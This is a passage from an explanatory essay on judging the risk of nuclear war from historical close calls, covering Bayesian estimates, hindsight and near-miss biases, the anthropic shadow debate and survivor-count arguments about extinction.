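| 10% | 35% | 83% |
| 50% | 0.1% | over 99.9% |

If all ten close calls were coin tosses between nuclear war and no war, we have had about the best possible result, which had a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. That is possible, but such a low probability is a reason to doubt that they were all coin tosses.

We can also reason backwards from the peaceful outcome to the chance per call. Call this chance *p*, and suppose that every value from 0 to 1 starts out equally likely. The chance of ten calls without a war is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, so after ten peaceful calls the average value of *p* is:

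∫*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁰d*p* ÷ ∫(1 − *p*)¹⁰d*p* = 1/132 ÷ 1/11 = 1/12

If historians then found fifty more close calls in the archives, the estimate would fall from 1 in 12 to 1 in 62. We should then expect more close calls in future but think each one less dangerous, and these two changes almost cancel out. The chance of at least one war is 48% over the next ten calls if ten are on record, and 50% over the next sixty if sixty are. Finding more close calls therefore hardly changes the forecast for a future period as long as the one on record, unless we also learn that some of them came very close to war.

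Those forecasts are alarming mainly because of the starting assumption. If every value of *p* is equally likely, the chance of getting through ten close calls without a war was only 1 in 11. If we instead start from an average of 1% (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99), ten peaceful calls lower the average only to 0.9%, and the chance of a war during the next ten is about 8%. Both calculations also treat our survival as ordinary evidence, which is safest for wars that many people would have survived to observe.

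Close calls also vary in how dangerous they are. Martin Hellman, an engineer who has applied risk analysis to nuclear deterrence, observes that a crisis can be more or less severe, unlike a power plant's cooling pump, which either works or fails. If one of ten close calls had a 30% chance of leading to war and the other nine had a 0.1% chance each, the chance of avoiding war in all ten would be 69%, and nearly all of the danger would come from a single event. Finding out what happened on B-59 would be more useful than adding another twenty false alarms to the list.

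The close calls are also not independent. Baum and colleagues list at least four incidents from the Cuban crisis besides the crisis itself. One began when a bear set off an intruder alarm in Minnesota, which triggered the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin and sent nuclear-armed aircraft towards the runway. If Kennedy and Khrushchev were both determined to avoid war, their caution protected the world in all of these incidents. In the extreme case, where ten calls each carry a 10% chance of war and the outcomes all depend on one factor, the chance of surviving them is 90%, compared with 35% if they were independent.

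### Models and forecasts

A simple estimate of the risk is one nuclear war in the 72 years from 1945 to when Baum and colleagues were writing. They reject this figure because the Second World War began before anyone had nuclear weapons, the danger changes with world politics, and the figure leaves out the close calls. They also worry that a large enough war might have left nobody to record it.

Their model instead divides nuclear war into 14 scenarios. In six, a government knowingly strikes first. Each of these starts with a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis, and then escalates either on purpose or by accident. In the other eight, a government wrongly believes that it is already under nuclear attack and thinks it is retaliating. The mistake may follow a real explosion, such as an accident or a terrorist bomb, or it may follow a false alarm from an exercise, a harmless event, a human error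 or a technical fault. The yearly rate of nuclear war is then:

λ = λ_T × P_T + λ_F × P_F

Here λ_T is the yearly rate of threats that could provoke a deliberate first strike, and P_T is the chance that such a threat provokes one. λ_F is the yearly rate of false beliefs about an attack, and P_F is the chance that such a belief leads to a launch.

Baum and colleagues do not put numbers into this formula, because they think doing so would involve too much guesswork. They offer their list of 60 incidents as a first step, but not all of them are close calls. One entry is the Second World War, and another is the Islamic State's attempt to buy "red mercury", a nuclear material that does not exist. The list has no entry for accidents on foreign soil, although an American bomber dropped four hydrogen bombs on and around the Spanish village of Palomares in 1966. Baum and colleagues put the Thule crash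 under home soil, although Greenland belongs to Denmark. The list also ends in 2018, four years before India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan.

Hellman did produce numbers in 2008, for a war between the United States and Russia that grows out of a crisis like the Cuban one. He counted three events in fifty years that could have started such a crisis, or 0.06 a year, and one of the three did. He had no data for the last two steps, so he gave each a range of 10% to 50%: the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the chance that this grows into full-scale war. Multiplying the steps gives:

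0.06 × 0.33 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.02% a year

0.06 × 0.33 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.5% a year

At a constant rate, that is a chance of between 2% and 39% over a century. The range comes entirely from the estimates for the two steps that have never happened. The first two figures are also uncertain, since both results would double if one more of the three events had become a crisis.

Other estimates vary even more. *Time to nuclear Armageddon* collects several, including 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.4% a year, and a range of 0.0001% to 7% a year for accidental war. It points out that the yearly risk cannot have been a constant 7%, because a nuclear war within 70 years would then have been 99% likely.

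Forecasters have since made their own estimates. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, Robert de Neufville, one of Baum's co-authors and an experienced forecaster, gave a 4% chance that nuclear use would kill at least one person by 1 July. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median for superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, was 1%. Spread evenly over the period, these are yearly risks of about 0.25% and 0.05%. Both fall within Hellman's range, which is somewhat reassuring, but the forecasters relied on the same thin record.

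### Could it easily have gone otherwise?

People who tell close-call stories usually end by saying that events could easily have gone the other way. That is a claim about other histories, and it needs evidence as much as a claim about this one. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six tests for such claims in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996):

- State clearly what changes and what is supposed to follow.
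- Make sure the steps linking the change to its result are consistent with each other and with the change.
- Alter as few known facts as possible.
- Rely on well-established theories about how people and states behave.
- Rely on well-established statistical patterns.
- Look for other things that should be true if the claim is right, and check them.

"If Arkhipov had sailed on another submarine, there would have been a nuclear war" does well on the first test because it is clear, and on the third because it changes only one man's posting. It does worse on the fifth, because in every known false alarm since 1945 somebody has stopped short of launching, usually without someone like Arkhipov there. This pattern isn't conclusive, since a launch might well have left us with no such record. The claim also depends on a theory of how Kennedy would have responded to the loss of a ship, and theories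 about this differ.

Historians can do the most with the sixth test. If Soviet leaders had seriously considered a first strike in November 1983, their allies' files, their generals' memories and the Politburo's agenda should contain some trace of it. Miles went through these and found almost nothing. Torigian opens *Article Review 1024* (2021), his review of Miles's work, by remarking that many of the most famous Cold War anecdotes are inaccurate. Khrushchev, for example, probably never banged his shoe on a table at the United Nations.

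Imagining an alternative in detail can also make it seem more likely than it is. Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow asked experts how likely the Cuban crisis had been to end more violently. Those who first broke the violent endings into specific possibilities gave them higher probabilities than those who judged them all together. Someone who has just read ten vivid accounts of near-disaster is in much the same position as the first group.

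Hindsight has the opposite effect. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. He told some readers that a particular ending had happened and told others nothing, then asked everyone how likely each ending had been, given only the events in the account. Readers who did not know the result put the probability of a British victory at about 34%, while those told that the British had won put it at about 57%. Readers told a false ending also gave that ending a higher probability. Everyone who judges the Cold War knows that it ended without a nuclear war, so we should expect most people to overestimate how likely that ending was.

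Near misses can make people more willing to take risks. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked people, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of a spacecraft project who had skipped a check. When the mission escaped disaster only by luck, they rated the manager about as highly as when nothing had gone wrong. In a second experiment, people steering a simulated Mars rover decided whether to drive through a storm. Those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were much more willing to drive, although everyone had the same figures for the chance of damage.

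Later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that the effect depends on how the escape is described. People were less inclined to insure a house when they heard that past hurricanes had not damaged it, but more inclined when they also heard that a tree had crushed a neighbour's car. A close call can therefore make a government more careless if officials remember that nothing happened, or more careful if they remember how close it came to disaster.

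Governments have responded to close calls with both caution and complacency. After the Korean airliner disaster, the Politburo decided not to shoot down the next foreign plane that strayed into Soviet airspace. In November 1979 a technician at the North American air defence command loaded a training tape into a live computer, and the screens showed a massive Soviet attack. The command later built a separate site for such tests. But a State Department official wrote that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence", and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Seven months after the training tape incident, a faulty computer chip set off the alarms again, and bomber crews got ready to take off.

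## Whether our survival hides how dangerous the past was

Historians can debate the nuclear close calls because people survived them. A disaster that killed everyone would have left no one to study it, so our history can't include one. This selection effect is called the anthropic shadow. If it works as some researchers claim, our history makes the world look safer than it is, and our survival should give us little comfort.

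Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, applied the idea to physics. Some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, might create a black hole or a kind of strange matter that would consume the Earth. Another fear was vacuum decay, in which empty space drops to a lower energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. According to an earlier technical report on these fears, if such disasters are possible, natural events like cosmic ray collisions are far more likely to cause them than the collider is.

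That is comforting only if the natural disasters are rare. Life on Earth has lasted nearly four billion years, but Tegmark and Bostrom argued that this doesn't show such disasters are rare, because observers can only ever find that their own planet has survived. In their view, our survival is compatible even with vacuum decay sterilising a typical region of space every 10,000 years (every 1,000 in the shorter version of the paper, in *Nature*), in which case we have been extremely lucky.

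They therefore looked for evidence that our survival could not distort. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole or strange matter in 4.6 billion years. This kind of evidence doesn't work for vacuum decay, because it would destroy us at the same moment we could first see it. But the Earth formed quite late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier, because few regions of space would last long enough to produce a late one.

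If the average time before vacuum decay were 2.5 billion years, only 5% of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as ours. At 1.1 billion years, only 0.1% would. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that natural disasters of this kind strike a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years, and that the risk from colliders is at most one in a trillion per year. They warned that these limits do not cover nuclear war or engineered microbes.

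### The factor of 5.5

The astronomer Milan Ćirković put the worry into a formula. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, considers a volcanic eruption like the one at Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago, which may have come close to wiping out humanity. Let P be the chance that such an eruption happens in a given period and Q the chance that humanity survives it. A history can reach the present without an eruption, which has a chance of 1 − P, or with an eruption that people survive, which has a chance of PQ. The chance that survivors have an eruption in their past is therefore:

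PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

If the chance of an eruption is P = 0.5 and the chance that humanity survives one is Q = 0.1, then 500 of 1,000 possible histories have no eruption, and humanity survives in all of them. The other 500 have an eruption, and humanity survives in only 50. Of the 550 histories with survivors, 50, or 1/11, have an eruption on record. The real chance of an eruption, 1/2, is 5.5 times as high.

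Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, used the same numbers and concluded that people systematically underestimate how often such disasters happen. The deadlier the disaster, the larger the underestimate. If only 1% of eruptions leave survivors, people underestimate the probability by a factor of 50.5. If no eruption leaves survivors, anyone alive will find no eruption in their past and the factor is infinite, so Ćirković and his co-authors thought history gives us no reliable estimate for events that would certainly kill everyone.

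Ćirković was originally arguing against the claim that complex life must be rare because it needs disasters of just the right strength. If the asteroid that struck the Earth about 65 million years ago had been much smaller or much larger, there would be no humans today. But any species that studies its planet's past will find that the disasters were survivable, so Ćirković thought we can't tell from our own record what is normal on other planets. He suggested looking at other planetary systems instead. Tau Ceti, a nearby star about twice as old as the Sun, seems to have around ten times as much comet and asteroid material as our solar system, so any Earth-like planet there has probably had a rougher history than ours.

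### Jack and the supervolcano

The formula is correct, but people disagree about what someone who doesn't know P should conclude from a historical record. Teruji Thomas argues in his 2024 paper that the shadow makes essentially no difference.

In Thomas's main example, there is one Earthling in each generation. Before each generation there is a chance P of a supervolcanic eruption, and each eruption has a chance Q of leaving life intact. Jack, the Earthling in a late generation, knows Q but not P. He learns from the rocks that eruptions preceded a certain fraction of generations without ending life. Thomas thinks that if there have been enough generations, Jack should become confident that P is close to this fraction, just as someone who tosses a coin many times should trust the fraction of heads.

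The case for the anthropic shadow rests largely on an analogy with fishing. Sarah fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes, and she catches only fish longer than six inches. She learns little about smaller fish, because they would have slipped through. But this inference assumes that the size of the holes has nothing to do with the fish in the pond. If Sarah knew that somebody had designed the net to catch every fish there, the large holes would be good evidence that the pond had no small fish.

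Thomas makes the same point about survivorship bias. If David seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, he learns almost nothing about the diet from none of them having had a fatal heart attack. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had lived to 100, the diet would look very healthy. Jack's case is like the specially designed net, because the Earth is more likely to have a late generation if eruptions are rare.

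This is true even if every eruption kills everyone. Jack could then never find an eruption in his past, but he should still conclude that P is close to zero. His observed rate of zero is probably a little too low, since P can't be negative, but so is the observed rate of heads after a coin has landed tails 1,000 times in a row.

To show that Jack's situation is like tossing a coin, Thomas changes one thing at a time. He first adds a dog that sometimes barks when it sees heads but happens to stay silent. If the coin lands heads four times and the dog has a 90% chance of barking each time, the chance of silence is 1 in 10,000 whether or not the coin is fair. So once we know the number of heads, the dog's silence adds nothing to what we know about the coin.

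Toby Crisford had made a similar argument in an earlier forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*. He imagines a planet where a catastrophe never kills anyone but may permanently turn the sky from blue to green. People who still have a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than they should expect in future. But a blue sky is also evidence that catastrophes are rare, and the two effects cancel exactly. These people can therefore ignore the colour of the sky and estimate the risk just by counting past catastrophes.

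Thomas then introduces Jill, who studies the Earth from Mars, where there is no risk of extinction, so she would have survived to record a fatal eruption. For her, eruptions are like heads and fatal eruptions are like barks, so she should estimate P from the observed rate. Jack and Jill can share everything they know about the Earth's history, including that they both exist. Jack then knows only one thing that Jill doesn't, which is "I am Jack". Their shared knowledge leaves each of them two possibilities, being Jack or being Jill, and the value of P doesn't affect which is more likely. Jack should therefore agree with Jill about P, even though only she could have found a fatal eruption.

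Jack knows without looking that there was no fatal eruption, but only because he knows that he is a late Earthling. Before he learned that, he could not rule out being Jill.

### Twenty-two periods

Thomas sums up his argument in three claims:

- A: The long survival of life is evidence that potentially fatal events are rare.
- B: Given that life has survived, the historical record is evidence that the true rate is rather higher than the observed one.
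- C: These effects cancel, so the true rate is probably close to the observed one.

He thinks Ćirković and colleagues concentrated on B and neglected A. Putting numbers into his example shows how the claims fit together. Suppose there have been 22 periods and two eruptions, and that each eruption had a 10% chance of leaving survivors. The observed rate is 1/11 per period. If we should multiply it by 5.5, the true chance of an eruption is 1/2 per period.

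The chance that life gets through one period is 1 − 0.9P, which is 55% if P is 1/2 and about 92% if P is 1/11. Among survivors, the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/11 if P is 1/2 and 1/101 if P is 1/11.

| What happened | Chance if P = 1/2 | Chance if P = 1/11 | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives 22 periods | 1 in 515,000 | 15% | 1/11, by 78,800 to 1 |
| Two eruptions, given survival | 28% | 1.9% | 1/2, by 15.3 to 1 |
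| Both | 1 in 1.8 million | 0.28% | 1/11, by 5,150 to 1 |

The second row is where the shadow comes from. Among people who have survived, two eruptions in 22 periods are much more common if P is 1/2. But if P is 1/2, hardly anyone survives. For an ordinary coin that lands heads twice in 22 tosses, the calculation is:

(1/11)² × (10/11)²⁰ ÷ (1/2)²² ≈ 5,150

This is the same result as for the volcano, so Jack can forget about the danger to his own existence and simply count eruptions.

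Thomas compares the mistake to misreading a medical test. If fewer than 1% of people with a disease test negative, a negative result is strong evidence that someone is healthy. But if they almost certainly had the disease before taking the test, they may well have it despite the result. Similarly, the second row is evidence for P = 1/2, but Jack's survival has already made that value very unlikely before he counts the eruptions.

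His starting beliefs also matter. If Jack had concluded from geology that 1/2 was a million times as likely as 1/11, he would still favour 1/2 by about 194 to 1 after considering all this evidence.

### Surviving Russian roulette

The natural objection is that only survivors ever do this calculation, so they should take their survival for granted and begin with the second row. The commenter Jonas Moss made a similar argument in reply to Crisford. He thought we should restrict the calculation to outcomes we could have observed.

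Crisford answered with an example based on Russian roulette. One gun has a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing and the other has a 999 in 1,000 chance. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and live. On Moss's view, you have learned nothing about which gun you are holding, so if you had to play again, you would have no reason to keep it rather than switch. But players who keep their gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while those who switch have about a 0.1% chance. Moss later withdrew his argument, though he was still uncomfortable with pretending that we could have observed our own non-existence.

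Will Howard raised a similar problem in the forum discussion of Thomas's paper. He imagined a game in which players draw green or red balls from a jar and die if they draw a red one. Those who survive many draws must then choose between one more draw and a fixed 10% chance of death. Since they have drawn only green balls, they will all conclude that red is rare and choose to draw again, even if the real chance of red is 20%.

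Howard first thought this made their reasoning faulty, but he changed his mind after thinking it through and simulating the game. Players with dangerous jars seldom live long enough to choose. For instance, if half the jars have a 20% chance of red and half have a 1% chance, only 1.4% of the players who survive 20 draws have a dangerous jar. The average risk of another draw for these survivors is about 1.3%, so they are right to prefer it to the fixed 10%.

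### How long humans have lasted

The shadow could make a practical difference to estimates of natural extinction risk. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimate this risk from how long humans have existed, which avoids having to list every natural danger. If the yearly extinction rate μ has been constant, the chance of surviving for t years is:

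e^(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the extinction risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. If it were 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. If we start instead with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the same one-in-ten standard gives a limit of 1 in 870,000 a year.

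Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors then asked whether survivorship bias could have distorted these limits. Our ancestors may have needed a very long time to develop language, writing and science. If so, anyone able to date a fossil will find a long human past, even if most species like ours go extinct early. The researchers call the ability to study one's own record "observerhood" and try four models of how long it takes to develop.

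In the simplest model, observerhood has the same chance of arising every year. Even if it typically takes billions of years, the limit of 1 in 14,000 weakens only to about 1 in 12,000, and the limit of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. The effect is small because a species at high risk of extinction has to become an observer quickly or not at all. If extinction typically takes 1,000 years and observerhood a million, the few species that become observers will have existed for about 1,000 years, whereas we have existed for 200,000.

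In one of the other models, the chance of observerhood rises over time, and in another, observerhood requires several steps. Both give similar results unless their settings make early observers almost impossible. With 16 steps, for example, the chance of observers within the first 100,000 years is less than 0.02%.

The fourth model is the exception because it assumes that observers always take exactly 200,000 years to develop. All observers would then have survived at least that long, whatever the risk, so the length of our past gives no information about extinction risk once we correct for selection. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a fixed time implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before this behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing seems to have varied a lot even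 within our species.

They also checked their limits against evidence that does not depend on our survival. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 556,000 a year for a single species. *Homo erectus* lasted for more than 1.7 million years. Both figures are consistent with the two limits based on the age of *Homo sapiens*.

Thomas thinks that the limits needed no correction, even if it took humans a fixed time to become observers and nobody could have asked the question any sooner. The correction takes as given that humans survived long enough to become observers and counts only the rest of the record as evidence, but surviving that long is itself evidence. The chance of surviving for 200,000 years is about 1 in 485 million at a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, but 82% at a risk of one in a million a year, so we should strongly favour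 the lower risk.

The probability of our evidence is the probability that humans survive for 200,000 years multiplied by the probability that they become observers within that time if they survive. For natural dangers, the second probability doesn't depend on the extinction rate, so it cancels out when we compare rates, and the original limits stand.

Thomas makes a similar criticism of Tegmark and Bostrom. In trying to avoid a bias, they used the late formation of the Earth as evidence but left out the fact that our region of space has lasted the full 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. Including that evidence raises the lower limit on the average time before vacuum decay from 2.5 billion years to about 4.5 billion.

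### People who might have been someone else

Thomas's argument depends on an assumption about self-locating evidence, which is evidence about who, where or when you are. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a world will contain 10 people or 100. Jacob lives there either way but doesn't yet know which person he is, and he gives each size a probability of 1/2. He had a one in ten chance of being Jacob in the small world and a one in a hundred chance in the large one, so learning "I am Jacob" favours the small world by 10 to 1. He now thinks the coin probably produced the small world.

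Thomas avoids this result by assuming that people in normal situations, who know who they are, should match their confidence to the known chances. Once Jacob learns his name, he should therefore give each size of world a probability of 1/2. Thomas is less concerned about what Jacob should have believed in the bizarre situation of not knowing who he was. Without the assumption about normal situations, we could not estimate the bias of an ordinary coin until we had worked out how the result of each toss might affect the number of people who ever live.

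Defenders of the Doomsday argument will disagree. If you reason as though you were a random member of all humanity, worlds where humanity dies out early become more likely than their known chances, because they contain fewer people you could have been. *Apocalypse Now?* uses this reasoning to conclude that the risk of a global catastrophe is above 0.2% a year. It also denies that we can avoid this conclusion by adopting the self-indication assumption (SIA), which gives extra weight to worlds with more people.

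Even the self-sampling assumption (SSA), on which the Doomsday argument relies, does not automatically imply the shadow. In the forum discussion of Thomas's paper, Trammell and Lukas Finnveden tested both rules on small imaginary worlds. Suppose every planet has the same risk of its life ending after the first period, and that risk is equally likely to be 50% or zero. No planet lasts more than two periods, and one person lives on each surviving planet in each period. You find yourself in the second period. How likely is it that the risk was 50%?

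| Rule | Probability that the risk was 50% |
|---|---|
| SIA, any number of planets | 33% |
| SSA, one planet | 33% |
| SSA, two planets | 37% |
| SSA, a very large number of planets | 40% |
| SSA, a very large number of planets, with only second-period people in the reference class | 50% |

For an ordinary event that nobody's existence depended on, such as a dry day, the answer would be 33%. The last row is the only one where survival is no evidence about the risk. With so many planets, some people will reach the second period whatever the risk, and if the reference class includes only those people, being one of them is unsurprising.

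Trammell thinks the 37% and 40% are higher because SSA favours worlds that will have fewer people, not because of an anthropic shadow. This effect makes the two rules disagree even in the first period, before anyone has survived anything, and the higher figures are what remains of it.

Crisford also found that he could make the shadow appear only by assuming many planets and a reference class like the one in the last row. He doubts that anyone could define such a class in real life. It might contain observers living 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began, or 100,000 years after their species developed language. He also points out that Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, had argued in *Anthropic Bias* that this kind of conclusion is scientifically respectable only if it doesn't depend much on the choice of class.

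The blogger Scott Alexander was less ready to dismiss the shadow. He accepted that it isn't obviously true, but thought it might still hold if there are many planets and we accept some strange reference classes, which he regards as unavoidable in this kind of reasoning. Crisford replies that people who treat their own existence as certain lose a popular explanation of why the laws of physics seem suited to life. That explanation says there are probably many universes, since otherwise it would be surprising that any had the right conditions. If our existence is never surprising, we don't need other universes to explain it.

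The question has remained open since the 2024 forum discussion of Thomas's paper. Under the rule that Brewer, Lewis and Goodman proposed in 2026, our existence shows only that the universe was reasonably likely to produce an observer somewhere. In a universe full of planets, that could be true even if most of them were deadly, so a shadow may be more plausible under this rule than Thomas allows. That depends on how the rule treats the further fact that our own planet has lasted so long.

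### Full weight, but how much weight?

Thomas's argument is stronger, because the versions of the shadow that survive his criticism need a reference class that hardly anyone would choose for any other purpose. If he is right, our survival counts fully in our favour. In the earlier example of careful, middling and careless worlds, survival raised our expected rank from 50% to 61%, and the fact that only survivors can calculate that figure is no reason to reduce it. The estimates of how dangerous each nuclear close call was, which treated peace as ordinary evidence, also hold for wars that would have killed everyone.

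However, survival improves our rank only if some histories were more dangerous than others. The rate of supervolcanic eruptions is about the same in all human histories, so evidence that it is low makes all of them look safer and leaves our rank unchanged. The danger from nuclear weapons might vary a great deal between histories or hardly at all, and our survival is also evidence about how much it varies.

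Suppose two possibilities are equally likely. Either every history since 1945 had a 90% chance of avoiding extinction, or half had a 90% chance and the other half a 10% chance. Survival is more likely under the first, so learning that we survived raises its probability from 50% to 64%. Under the first possibility, we tie with every other history and our rank is 50%. Under the second, our history was probably one of the safer ones, and our expected rank is 70%. Weighting each possibility by its probability gives an overall expected rank of 57%.

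The nuclear age has also been very short compared with the 200,000 years used to set the limits on natural risk. If we apply the one-in-ten standard to its eighty years, we can conclude only that the risk of extinction has probably been below 2.8% a year. The stricter one-in-a-million standard rules out only risks above about 16% a year.

These limits are far too weak to rule out risks that ought to worry us. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if one nuclear war in a thousand caused human extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their most cautious limit for all natural dangers combined. Using Kennedy's lower figure, the risk was about 1 in 3,000. A world that ran this risk every year for eighty years would still have a 97% chance of surviving, so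 our survival is almost no evidence that we were more careful than that.

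## Catastrophes that would have left survivors

One forum writer listed 42 nuclear close calls and 57 laboratory accidents, and argued that we would see the same world whether humanity's chance of surviving had been one in a hundred or one in a trillion. The writer concluded that our survival is almost no evidence of how dangerous the past was, or of how well governments handle such dangers.

Commenters replied that nothing on either list would have killed everyone. In 1967, the Marburg virus infected 31 people exposed to imported monkeys, and seven died. Smallpox that escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham in 1978 killed one person. One commenter thought a pathogen able to kill everybody was hardly feasible in the past, because too many populations are isolated and human immune systems are too good.

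Another objection is that even a nuclear war would have killed at most a quarter of humanity, since each side had only a few thousand bombs and aimed most of them at rural military targets. That count is far too low for the 1980s, but the objection doesn't depend on the figure of a quarter. If a war leaves many people alive, they can record it. If such wars happen in most histories, many people must be living after one, and we have to explain why we aren't among them.

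The forum writer answered that a disaster that kills half the population halves the number of people left to observe it, so selection still leads us to underestimate the danger. This is true under some rules for reasoning about observers, but the size of the underestimate depends on how many people die.

### How many people a nuclear war would kill

The best-known recent estimate comes from a 2022 study by Lili Xia of Rutgers University and her colleagues. They modelled how soot from burning cities would block sunlight, cool the planet and reduce harvests. According to The Nation's *How Worldwide Famine Would Follow Even a “Limited” Nuclear War*, they found that a war between India and Pakistan using less than 3% of the world's nuclear weapons could kill tens of millions of people immediately and cause famine for a third of the Earth. They estimated that a war between the United States and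 Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, over 60% of those now alive, mostly through starvation.

Those figures assume that countries stop trading food and do little to adapt. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* contrasts them with a 2024 study, which found that continued trade, food aid and rapid changes in food production might prevent many or even all of the famine deaths. But a 2025 study found that even a smaller nuclear war would severely disrupt trade.

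The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review of the climate science requested by the US Congress, identifies major uncertainties at every stage, from how much would burn to what would happen to society. It leaves out radioactive fallout and, according to a blogger's summary, energyskeptic's *Environmental effects of nuclear winter*, does not estimate deaths. The death toll from a large war could therefore be anything from a few per cent of humanity to well over half.

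Extinction is much harder to cause. Luisa Rodriguez studied the aftermath of civilisational collapse with funding from the Forethought Foundation. She thinks extinction would be very unlikely after a catastrophe that killed 90% of people and caused a nuclear winter, and fairly unlikely even if 99.99% died, which would leave about 800,000 people. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

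One reason is that survivors would live in many separate groups. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is:

0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 3,000

If the survivors of a nuclear war formed 80 groups of 100,000 people, each with a 99% chance of dying out, there would be a 45% chance that all of them died out. But Rodriguez finds it implausible that a group that large would be so likely to die out. Calculations like this treat the groups' fates as independent, and a nuclear winter would affect many groups at once, so the true chances are higher. Still, it is hard to see how a nuclear war would cause human extinction.

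### Nuclear fine-tuning

In *Nuclear Fine-Tuning and the Illusion of Teleology*, Ember Reed (2022) tried to explain why we don't find ourselves living after a nuclear war by borrowing from a debate about God. Some philosophers see evidence of a designer in the fact that physics suits life, and others reply that there may be many universes. Reed thinks the same reply works against people who credit deterrence and safety rules for the absence of nuclear war. If there are many versions of Earth, most people could be living on peaceful ones even if most Earths have been destroyed.

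Reed uses four close calls to argue that the danger was high: the submarine B-59, the Norwegian rocket and two accidents in the United States. In 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. In 1980 a dropped tool damaged a missile in Arkansas, and hours later an explosion threw the missile's nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. If each of the four had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one all four times was 1 in 16. Reed then adds the many other dangers of the period and assumes, for the sake of argument, that the chance of a global nuclear catastrophe before 2020 was 95%.

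To work out how many people would have a catastrophe in their past, let X be the share of worlds that had one. Let A be the average population of those worlds and B the average population of the others. The share of people who live in a world that had a catastrophe is then:

AX ÷ (AX + B(1 − X))

Reed illustrates this with two islands, one of which has just had a volcanic eruption. If 10 people live on that island and 20 on the other, half the islands have had an eruption, but only a third of the people live on the island that erupted.

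Now suppose a nuclear war kills 95% of people, and half of all worlds have had one. Only 5% of people live in those worlds. If 95% of worlds have had a war, the share is:

0.05 × 0.95 ÷ (0.05 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.05) ≈ 49%

So 51% of people would see no nuclear war in their history, even though 19 in 20 worlds had been through one. Reed concludes that our position as observers explains why we see no war, and that the risk may have been very high.

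But peaceful histories would be even less surprising if the risk had been low. If 5% of worlds have had a war that kills 95% of people, 99.7% of people see no war, compared with 51% if 95% of worlds have had one. The absence of war therefore favours a 5% risk over a 95% risk by 99.7 to 51, or about 2 to 1. If we counted worlds equally, whatever their population, it would favour the lower risk by 95 to 5, or 19 to 1.

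| Share of people a war kills | See no war if the risk is 95% | See no war if the risk is 5% | Evidence for the lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5% | 95.5% | 17 to 1 |
| 60% | 12% | 98% | 8 to 1 |
| 95% | 51% | 99.7% | 2 to 1 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | None |

On this way of counting, selection hides most of the evidence about the risk of a war that would kill nearly everyone, but hardly any of it for a war that would kill one person in ten. Even if a war would kill 60% of people, which is close to the worst current estimates for one between the United States and Russia, peace is still fairly strong evidence that the risk was low.

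Whether we count worlds or people also affects our rank. If 95% of worlds have had a war, our world does better than those and ties with the rest, so its rank is 97.5%. If only 5% have, its rank is 52.5%. If we start with even odds between these two cases and count worlds equally, our expected rank is 55%. If we count people instead, and wars kill 95% of people, it is 68%, because it is harder to rule out that we were extremely lucky. So if Reed is right, our outcome may rank higher than it seems to, but more of it is due to luck.

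The formula doesn't set an upper limit on the risk, though it is easy to misread it that way. In the comments on the forum version, *Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, one reader supposed that a war would kill 5 billion of the world's 8 billion people. Most people would then live in peaceful worlds as long as fewer than 8/11 of worlds, or 73%, had had a war. The reader inferred that the true share was no more than 73%. Reed answered that it could be higher, because it wouldn't be very surprising to be in a minority. If 90% of worlds had had such a war, 23% of people would still live in peaceful ones.

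Reed also thinks that many worlds make a long run of luck less mysterious. If 10 million people each toss a coin ten times, nearly 10,000 of them will get ten heads. The large number of people explains why somebody gets ten heads, but your own chance is still 1 in 1,024. The philosopher Ian Hacking called a similar mistake the inverse gambler's fallacy, in which a gambler walks into a casino, sees a double six and concludes that the dice have been rolling all night.

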